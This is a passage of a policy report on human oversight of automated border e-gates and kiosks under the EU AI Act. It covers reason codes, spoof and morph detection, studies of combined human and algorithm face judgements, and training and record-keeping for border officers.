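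Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This would matter if cameras in an arrivals hall picked out a wanted person from the crowd. The rule does not apply to an e-gate that only compares a traveller with her own passport, because that is biometric verification and she is taking part in it.

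The rule also has an exception for border control, migration, asylum and law enforcement, but only where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Where the rule does apply, the word "separately" is important, because a second officer who already knows the first one's opinion is likely to lean towards it.

### Which border systems are high-risk

There is a good argument that an ordinary e-gate falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, where the entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a police officer who compares a driver's fingerprint only with the print stored on the driver's identity card. A gate that compares a traveller's face only with the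 photo on their passport chip does much the same.

Border control has its own entry, however, with a narrower exclusion. Point 7(d) covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people and excludes the verification of travel documents, but does not mention one-to-one comparison. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page treats live face recognition at a crossing point as high-risk if it compares camera images with templates in connected systems and returns "identity hits" for an operator to act on. A gate that compares a visitor with her EES file resembles this example because the reference image is in a database, not her passport.

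A manufacturer could answer that a "hit" implies a search among many people. The EES Regulation supports this distinction, since it uses "identification" only for one-to-many searches. But the answer is less convincing for EES kiosks, because the same machine can carry out both one-to-one verification and one-to-many searches. If a kiosk finds no file for a traveller or cannot verify her identity, it must search the database to see whether she is registered under another identity.

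The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Human involvement would not change the classification, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by pointing to the officer who reviews every refusal.

#### Spoof detectors

Annex III does not mention spoof detectors by name. According to Recital 54 of the AI Act, biometric systems used solely to enable cybersecurity and personal data protection measures should not be high-risk. A manufacturer could argue that this covers a spoof detector, because it protects the face or fingerprint comparison from attack and does not establish anyone's identity.

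This argument is weak on the word "solely", because at a border the alarm also sends a person to an officer, who may question her or refuse her entry. The European Commission considers a comparable device, a sensor that detects people hidden in vehicles, high-risk because its alerts prompt second-line checks. The comparison is imperfect, since that sensor detects people and a spoof detector looks for signs of a fake. But a gate usually combines the detector's result with the face comparison before it opens, and under the draft guidelines, the combination would then be assessed. A detector inside a high-risk kiosk would probably be part of a high-risk system, even if the same detector sold separately were not high-risk.

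The Commission excludes morph-detection software from the high-risk category when it verifies travel documents at the border, but includes it when officials use it to examine a visa application. The case for high-risk status is therefore strongest for an EES kiosk with a spoof detector, and weakest for a passport-only gate for EU citizens. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

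### When the rules start to apply

The Omnibus of 2026, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include border control, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in regulated products.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gave AI components of large EU databases, including the EES, a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 if those components entered service before 2 August 2027. The EES Regulation's list of the system's parts includes the central system, the national interfaces and the communication links, but not kiosks or e-gates. The systems involved in a single refusal could therefore have different deadlines, with 2027 for a high-risk kiosk and 2030 for the central software that searched for the traveller's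 fingerprints.

British data protection law entitles people to human intervention when an organisation takes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, so it may still count as such when an officer merely confirms what the screen shows. In the US, a federal rule that took effect in December 2025 allows CBP to photograph all foreign travellers on entry and exit, while US citizens may decline and have an officer inspect their passports. Unlike Article 14, the US rule does not list what an officer must be able to understand about the machine.

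### Whether a red light is enough

Suppose a gate shows the operator only a red light when it refuses a traveller. The operator can stop the gate and send the traveller to a colleague, and training can explain automation bias. But the light does not show whether the face comparison, the chip or the spoof detector caused the refusal. The operator therefore cannot usefully interpret the refusal, and can base a decision to override it only on what they see through the window. If the gate is a high-risk system, a bare red light probably falls short of Article 14. It also provides less than Frontex recommended in 2015.

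Border authorities can reasonably reply that the officer who sees the light does not have to diagnose the fault alone, because a refusal leads to a manual check and, if necessary, to the second line. The Code already requires enough specialised and properly trained border guards, and nobody may refuse a visitor entry without giving reasons. Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and it lets border authorities carry out some of the measures themselves. A manufacturer could add that too much detail on the screen would distract an operator who has only seconds for each traveller.

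This reply is persuasive about the traveller's rights. A red light that leads to a fair and careful check does little harm, even if the first officer never learns what caused it. But the officer who carries out that check still needs to know what failed, or she may examine the passport when the problem was the fingerprint. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a similar view from specialists in AI governance. They said that oversight depends on people with enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to recognise when something may be wrong. Literacy and training do not give an officer information that the machine does not show, and Article 14 itself requires appropriate interface tools.

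The reply also covers only the travellers the gate refuses. Under the Borders Code, the supervising officer is responsible for detecting impostors the gate accepts too, but a green light gives her no reason to check them again.

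## Designs that help officers separate faults from deception

The simplest improvement on a bare red light is a reason code, a short label on the operator's screen that identifies the check that failed. FastPass, an EU project that tested automated checks at Vienna airport, Greek ports and a Romanian land crossing, gave operators only limited detail about face checks. *Recommendations for future ABC installations* (Toivonen and Kojo, 2017) reports that the screen showed both pictures and whether they matched, but no match score.

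Five codes would cover most exceptions.

| Reason code | Detail the officer needs with it | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor capture | Image quality at each attempt | An unusable image and a real mismatch |
| Failed match | The score, the threshold and both images | A narrow miss and a face that is nothing like the photograph |
| Spoof alarm | The detector's score and its limit | Doubt about the sample and doubt about identity |
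| Chip error | The step that failed | A dead chip, a missing certificate and altered data |
| Record conflict | The files or entries that disagree | A gap in the database and a problem with the traveller's face or fingers |

A code shows which check failed, but not why. In the LivDet competition, altered images of fake fingerprints often gave the software nothing to compare, so an attack can appear as "poor capture". A border authority should therefore not treat that code as proof of a harmless fault.

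The screen should also show the machine's recent fault history. Suppose a spoof detector normally flags 1 per cent of honest travellers, but a dirty sensor has raised the rate at one kiosk to 10 per cent in the past hour. If the detector still catches 90 per cent of fakes, an alarm there multiplies the odds of deception by 9 instead of 90. On the US figures, the odds are then about 1 to 48,000, so the officer should first clean the sensor or move the traveller to another kiosk.

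The fairest comparison for a gate is with its own record at the same hour on other days, because gates near the queue attract less experienced travellers. That record should also list changes to software, thresholds and lighting. Toivonen and Kojo warn that new lighting can improve face recognition while worsening video surveillance.

Suppliers must use the same definitions for codes and histories, and someone has to maintain the logs. Magnasco wants consistent reporting of chip failures and better ways to test a chip's condition during routine inspection. The case for these measures rests mainly on reasoning, because it is unclear how much more often they would help officers find the right cause.

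### A second check with different weaknesses

Repeating a check on the same sensor adds little information because the cause of the first failure is usually still there. Checking a different biometric is more useful because it has different weaknesses. Suppose 300 honest travellers fail a fingerprint check. If 60 per cent of them fail again on the same scanner, 180 still need an officer. If the gate compares their faces instead and wrongly rejects 5 per cent, only 15 need an officer.

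The real number would be somewhat higher, because an older traveller may have both worn fingers and an old photograph. A face comparison would still clear far more honest people than a second fingerprint scan, and the EES rules already require officers to switch between face and fingerprints when one fails.

A gate that accepts either a face or a fingerprint match gives an impostor two chances to pass. If each comparison wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of strangers, the two together accept about 0.2 per cent. A face match also does little to clear someone who is disguising their fingerprints to avoid being recognised, so after a fingerprint spoof alarm the officer should look at the fingers even if the face matches.

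### The D4FLY trials

D4FLY, an EU project that ran from September 2019 to August 2022 with a budget of nearly €7 million, combined many more sensors. Travellers first enrolled at a kiosk that scanned their passport and recorded their irises, their body shape, and 2D, 3D and thermal images of their face. They then walked through a corridor whose sensors compared them with the stored data, and a border guard received the result on a tablet. Travellers' phones carried their identity, according to Frontex's *Faster and more secure border control* (2022).

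Using more than one type of sensor could help an officer tell a fault from spoofing. Poor lighting may spoil an ordinary photograph but leave a thermal image usable, whereas a mask may change both. If the officer sees each sensor's result separately, the pattern of failures is a clue to the cause.

AlgorithmWatch's *D4FLY*, a profile by an organisation that studies automated decision-making, lists where the partners tried out the technology:

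- the Netherlands, for document checks, in three demonstrations between October 2020 and April 2022
- a Lithuanian land border post with manual passport checks, in August 2021
- the port of Piraeus in Greece, for travellers who arrive in waves, in February 2022
- Portsmouth in the UK, for checks on board a coach, with the final demonstration in June 2022

At the final demonstration, the system detected contact lenses with false iris patterns, a passport with a morphed photograph and two types of mask. Frontex gives no error rates, and neither does CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's own summary. If the testers presented each deception once, a system that catches only half of such attempts would still catch all four in one demonstration out of 16. Neither source reports how many honest participants the system wrongly stopped, so the result is weak evidence about false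 alarms.

CORDIS's *Smart tools streamline identity verification at border crossing points* claims that the corridor significantly helps to cut long queues, but gives no figures. Travellers who choose to use it must enrol beforehand, which moves some of the work to the kiosk. According to AlgorithmWatch, the project's coordinator, the German identity company Veridos, said in December 2023 that some of the products were already in use while others still needed basic research.

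D4FLY also developed a prototype that, instead of giving separate reason codes, merged match scores, spoofing and morphing incidents, document fraud and unusual travel patterns into a red, yellow or green light. AlgorithmWatch calls this risk assessment "ripe for abuse". It also makes diagnosis harder, because officers can't tell from a yellow light alone whether to examine the photograph closely for a possible morph or ask about an unusual journey.

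FastPass had a similar module that merged biometric results with other events into alarms. Toivonen and Kojo stress that such a module depends on good data, which is very hard to get when confirmed cases of deception are so rare. If an authority wants a combined warning, the operator should at least see which results produced it.

### Sending only uncertain cases to an officer

An algorithm that reports its confidence level can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary on the University of Reading's website, recommends this for morphed photographs. It draws on Godage and colleagues' tests of border guards and on research into combining human and machine decisions.

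Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection* with 787 participants, about 4 per cent of whom analysed faces professionally. Participants saw a trusted picture beside a suspect one, decided whether the suspect picture had been manipulated, and rated their confidence. The manipulated pictures were morphs, face swaps and retouched photographs.

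The researchers then combined each person's rating with an algorithm's score in several ways. In the conditional method, the human rating counted only if the algorithm's score fell within an uncertain range. They set this range so that people would judge about a fifth of the pictures. The table gives results for the test in which a quarter of the suspect pictures were manipulated. Its last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall that Ibsen and colleagues report.

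| Method | Accuracy | Genuine pictures flagged | Manipulated pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 65% | 41% | 15% |
| Algorithm alone | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of both on every picture | 68% | 38% | 14% |
| Average of both on uncertain pictures only | 80% | 17% | 29% |
| Software trained to combine both | 85% | 10% | 32% |

Averaging people's decisions with the algorithm's on every picture was less accurate than using the algorithm alone. The conditional method was more accurate, but only because it raised fewer false alarms, and it missed slightly more manipulated pictures. Its uncertain range included only pictures that the algorithm rated as probably manipulated, so people could clear a suspect picture but never saw one that the algorithm had accepted. An e-gate that sends only its refusals to an officer has the same limitation.

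The algorithm's score of 75 per cent was no better than always answering "genuine", because three quarters of the pictures were genuine. A method that flags 17 per cent of genuine pictures would also stop 1,700 of every 10,000 honest travellers, which is far too many for a border.

Sending only uncertain cases to officers saves them time and corrects some false alarms, but it does not protect against confident mistakes. An unfamiliar fake may get a high score and never reach an officer. A border authority could also send officers a small random sample of confident acceptances, though this would delay some honest travellers.

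### Combining independent scores

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the power of partnership* that, for ordinary face matching, a person's and a machine's scores should be combined only if the two are about equally accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random pair of images of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of images of different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

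In the main test, 73 people rated 84 pairs of faces, and the machine scored 0.947. Averaging the machine's ratings with each person's raised the mean score to 0.962, but about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the machine alone. The researchers then combined ratings only if the person's score was within 0.092 of the machine's, and otherwise used the machine's ratings alone. The mean rose to 0.969, and no result fell below 0.947. A person who scored 0.855 could therefore improve the machine's result, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

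In a second test with 184 people and another algorithm, the limit on the useful gap was 0.188. The limit evidently depends on the test and the algorithm, so an authority would have to measure it for its own officers. Phillips and colleagues also chose each limit from the same data they used to measure the benefit, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would with new faces. The algorithm in the main test dates from 2015, and fewer officers may perform close enough to a current one.

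People can also combine their judgements. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, simulated groups of up to seven from the answers of 223 participants. Groups were much more accurate than single examiners, especially when confident answers counted for more. Seven people are too many to consult at a gate, but two or three officers could separately judge a difficult photograph at the second line.

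An average of scores is most useful for flagging cases that need another look. It cannot replace the officer's decision, because the law makes a border guard responsible for the crossing and the average does not show why a check failed.

### The officer's judgement before the machine's verdict

Combining the officer's score with the machine's works only if the officer's score is independent, which is a good reason to ask for it before showing the machine's verdict. The officer would compare the two pictures, record "same", "different" or "unsure", and then see the machine's reason code and score. Showing the verdict first, as is usual, is quicker but can change how similar the pictures must look for the officer to judge them a match.

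There is little direct evidence on the order, but Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people judge matches without a verdict. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with some genuine pairs. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the loosest security settings. This rose to 21 per cent at the strictest, because strangers who pass a strict threshold look very alike.

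A strict threshold is still safer overall. If reviewers with this skill checked every acceptance, about 90 in a million strangers would get past both the algorithm and the reviewer when the algorithm accepts one stranger in 1,000, compared with about two in a million when it accepts one in 100,000.

But the volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. Nine of each volunteer's 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than an officer would be. Reviewing every accepted traveller this way could still overwhelm the second line.

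The choice of algorithm also affects how well reviewers catch errors. At the strictest settings, the share of errors that volunteers missed varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. An authority that buys a system should therefore test it together with the people who will supervise it.

Officers who answer before seeing the verdict can still be swayed when it is wrong, as the experiment by Hua and colleagues showed. Their first answer is useful if the system saves it and a disagreement leads to a second check instead of a quick change of mind.

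If a gate sends only refused travellers for review, the officer knows the verdict before seeing it. Mixing in an equal number of accepted travellers would hide the verdict. With 38 exceptions an hour and five seconds for each judgement, judging both groups would add about six minutes of work an hour.

### Covert tests and feedback

Border authorities see few confirmed cases of some kinds of deception. iMARS, an EU project on morphed photographs, surveyed 20 agencies, including passport offices and border posts. About half had never discovered a morph, and the others had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*.

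Covert tests supply cases with known answers. The authority sends testers through the border as impostors, as CBP has done, and counts how many the officers stop. It should also send honest testers whose fingerprints scan badly, because otherwise an officer who suspects everyone would get a perfect score.

Such tests take many staff hours. If officers missed 14 of 100 impostors, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 22 per cent. An authority would need to pool results from many officers to tell whether officers miss more impostors at busy times.

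Airport baggage screening offers a cheaper model, included here because comparable evidence from border checks is missing. Software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed them. Screeners therefore see apparent threats more often than passengers bring real ones.

A border version of the baggage-screening method could show the operator a test pair of faces between real travellers. Based on the US figures, one pair per eight-hour shift would appear about 43 times as often as impostors do at seven busy gates. But the operator may recognise the test by looking through the window and seeing nobody there, and comparing two pictures gives no practice in explaining a spoof alarm. Success in baggage screening would not show that the method works at a border.

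Feedback from the second line should cover confirmed faults as well as confirmed deception. An officer who learns that a suspicious fingertip was a healed burn can use that knowledge the next time. Officers should also hear when the authority corrects an accusation.

### Training, rotation and local experts

FastPass trained border guards in groups of up to five, usually for two hours. The guards used the gates as travellers, tried to outsmart them and often watched real passengers go through. Most said they felt confident about how the gates worked, and Toivonen and Kojo add that the exercises created trust in the system. Neither confidence nor trust shows that a guard can recognise a fault. Testing guards on the same set of exceptions, with known causes, before and after the course would be a better measure.

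CORDIS's *A human impact approach to smarter border control* describes BODEGA's training game, which simulates work with technical systems, document checks and conversations with travellers. Officers could use such a game to practise rare cases without delaying anyone, but CORDIS gives no figures on whether the game improves performance.

Teaching people about a particular deception can help them detect it. Godage and colleagues report that in the experiments by Robertson's team, people who had learned about morphs and received tips misjudged 21 per cent of them, significantly fewer than people who had not. Part of the difference may have arisen because only the informed group could choose "morph" as an answer.

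Authorities could also select officers for difficult comparisons, using a short test, which is a better guide than an officer's own opinion. In the study by Ibsen and colleagues, the best 5 per cent of participants on one of two tests scored 74 per cent on the other, against 66 per cent for everyone who took both. Selecting people by how good they said they were at recognising faces gave a smaller improvement.

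Frontex recommends rotating officers between the monitoring station and the gates to help them stay attentive. Rotation may also help them diagnose failures, because an officer who has just helped several people with stiff fingers will recognise the problem more easily on the screen. Each change requires a short handover, which should cover any machine with an unusual number of failures.

The expert users whom Frontex wants at each site could monitor each machine's fault history and decide whether to clean, recalibrate or close it, so other officers would not have to guess. But each site needs an expert user on every shift, and Toivonen and Kojo warn authorities not to underestimate the maintenance budget.

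### Secrecy, crowded screens and longer queues

Detailed codes could help attackers if travellers saw them, because a person who learns which check failed also learns which checks passed. The traveller's display should therefore give only practical advice, such as where to put the passport, and otherwise direct the person to an officer. Toivonen and Kojo recommend letting travellers continue forward after a failed check and using doors or barriers to guide them to a guard. BODEGA restricted its online toolbox to border authorities because some of its information was sensitive. However, a traveller who is refused entry is still entitled to precise reasons.

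Screens that show more information could also overload the operator. FastPass limited the display to one or two monitors. Toivonen and Kojo advise showing only relevant information on the main screen and making important messages look different from trivial ones. A single reason code fits this advice if the scores, fault history and other details appear only on request. Second-line officers have more time and can start with the full record.

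The objection about queues is the most serious. In the earlier example of seven gates with a 3 per cent exception rate, one officer spent a minute on each exception and travellers waited 1.7 minutes on average. An extra 20 seconds per exception would raise the wait to seven minutes. But if an automatic second check cleared half the exceptions before they reached the officer, and the rest still took a minute each, the wait would fall to about half a minute. Extra checks should therefore run at the machine where possible, and officers should save longer checks for cases where the result could change their decision.

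### What to record

A border authority can judge these measures only if it links each exception to its eventual cause. The number of reversals alone is ambiguous, because an officer who often overrules the gate may be correcting its mistakes or admitting impostors. The records should include:

- **Exceptions:** reason code, machine, time, traveller's age group and the result of every retry or second check
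- **Officers' judgements:** the answer before the machine's verdict and the final decision
- **Reversals:** refusals and acceptances that officers overruled, with their reasons and the later outcome
- **Causes:** confirmed technical fault, traveller's body or behaviour, confirmed deception, or unresolved
- **Later-corrected accusations:** the original evidence, the harm to the traveller and the time until correction
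- **Covert tests:** missed impostors and wrongly suspected honest testers, counted separately
- **Sampled acceptances:** errors that a second officer finds among travellers whom the gate let through
- **Working conditions:** gates per operator, time per exception, queue length, outages and suspended checks
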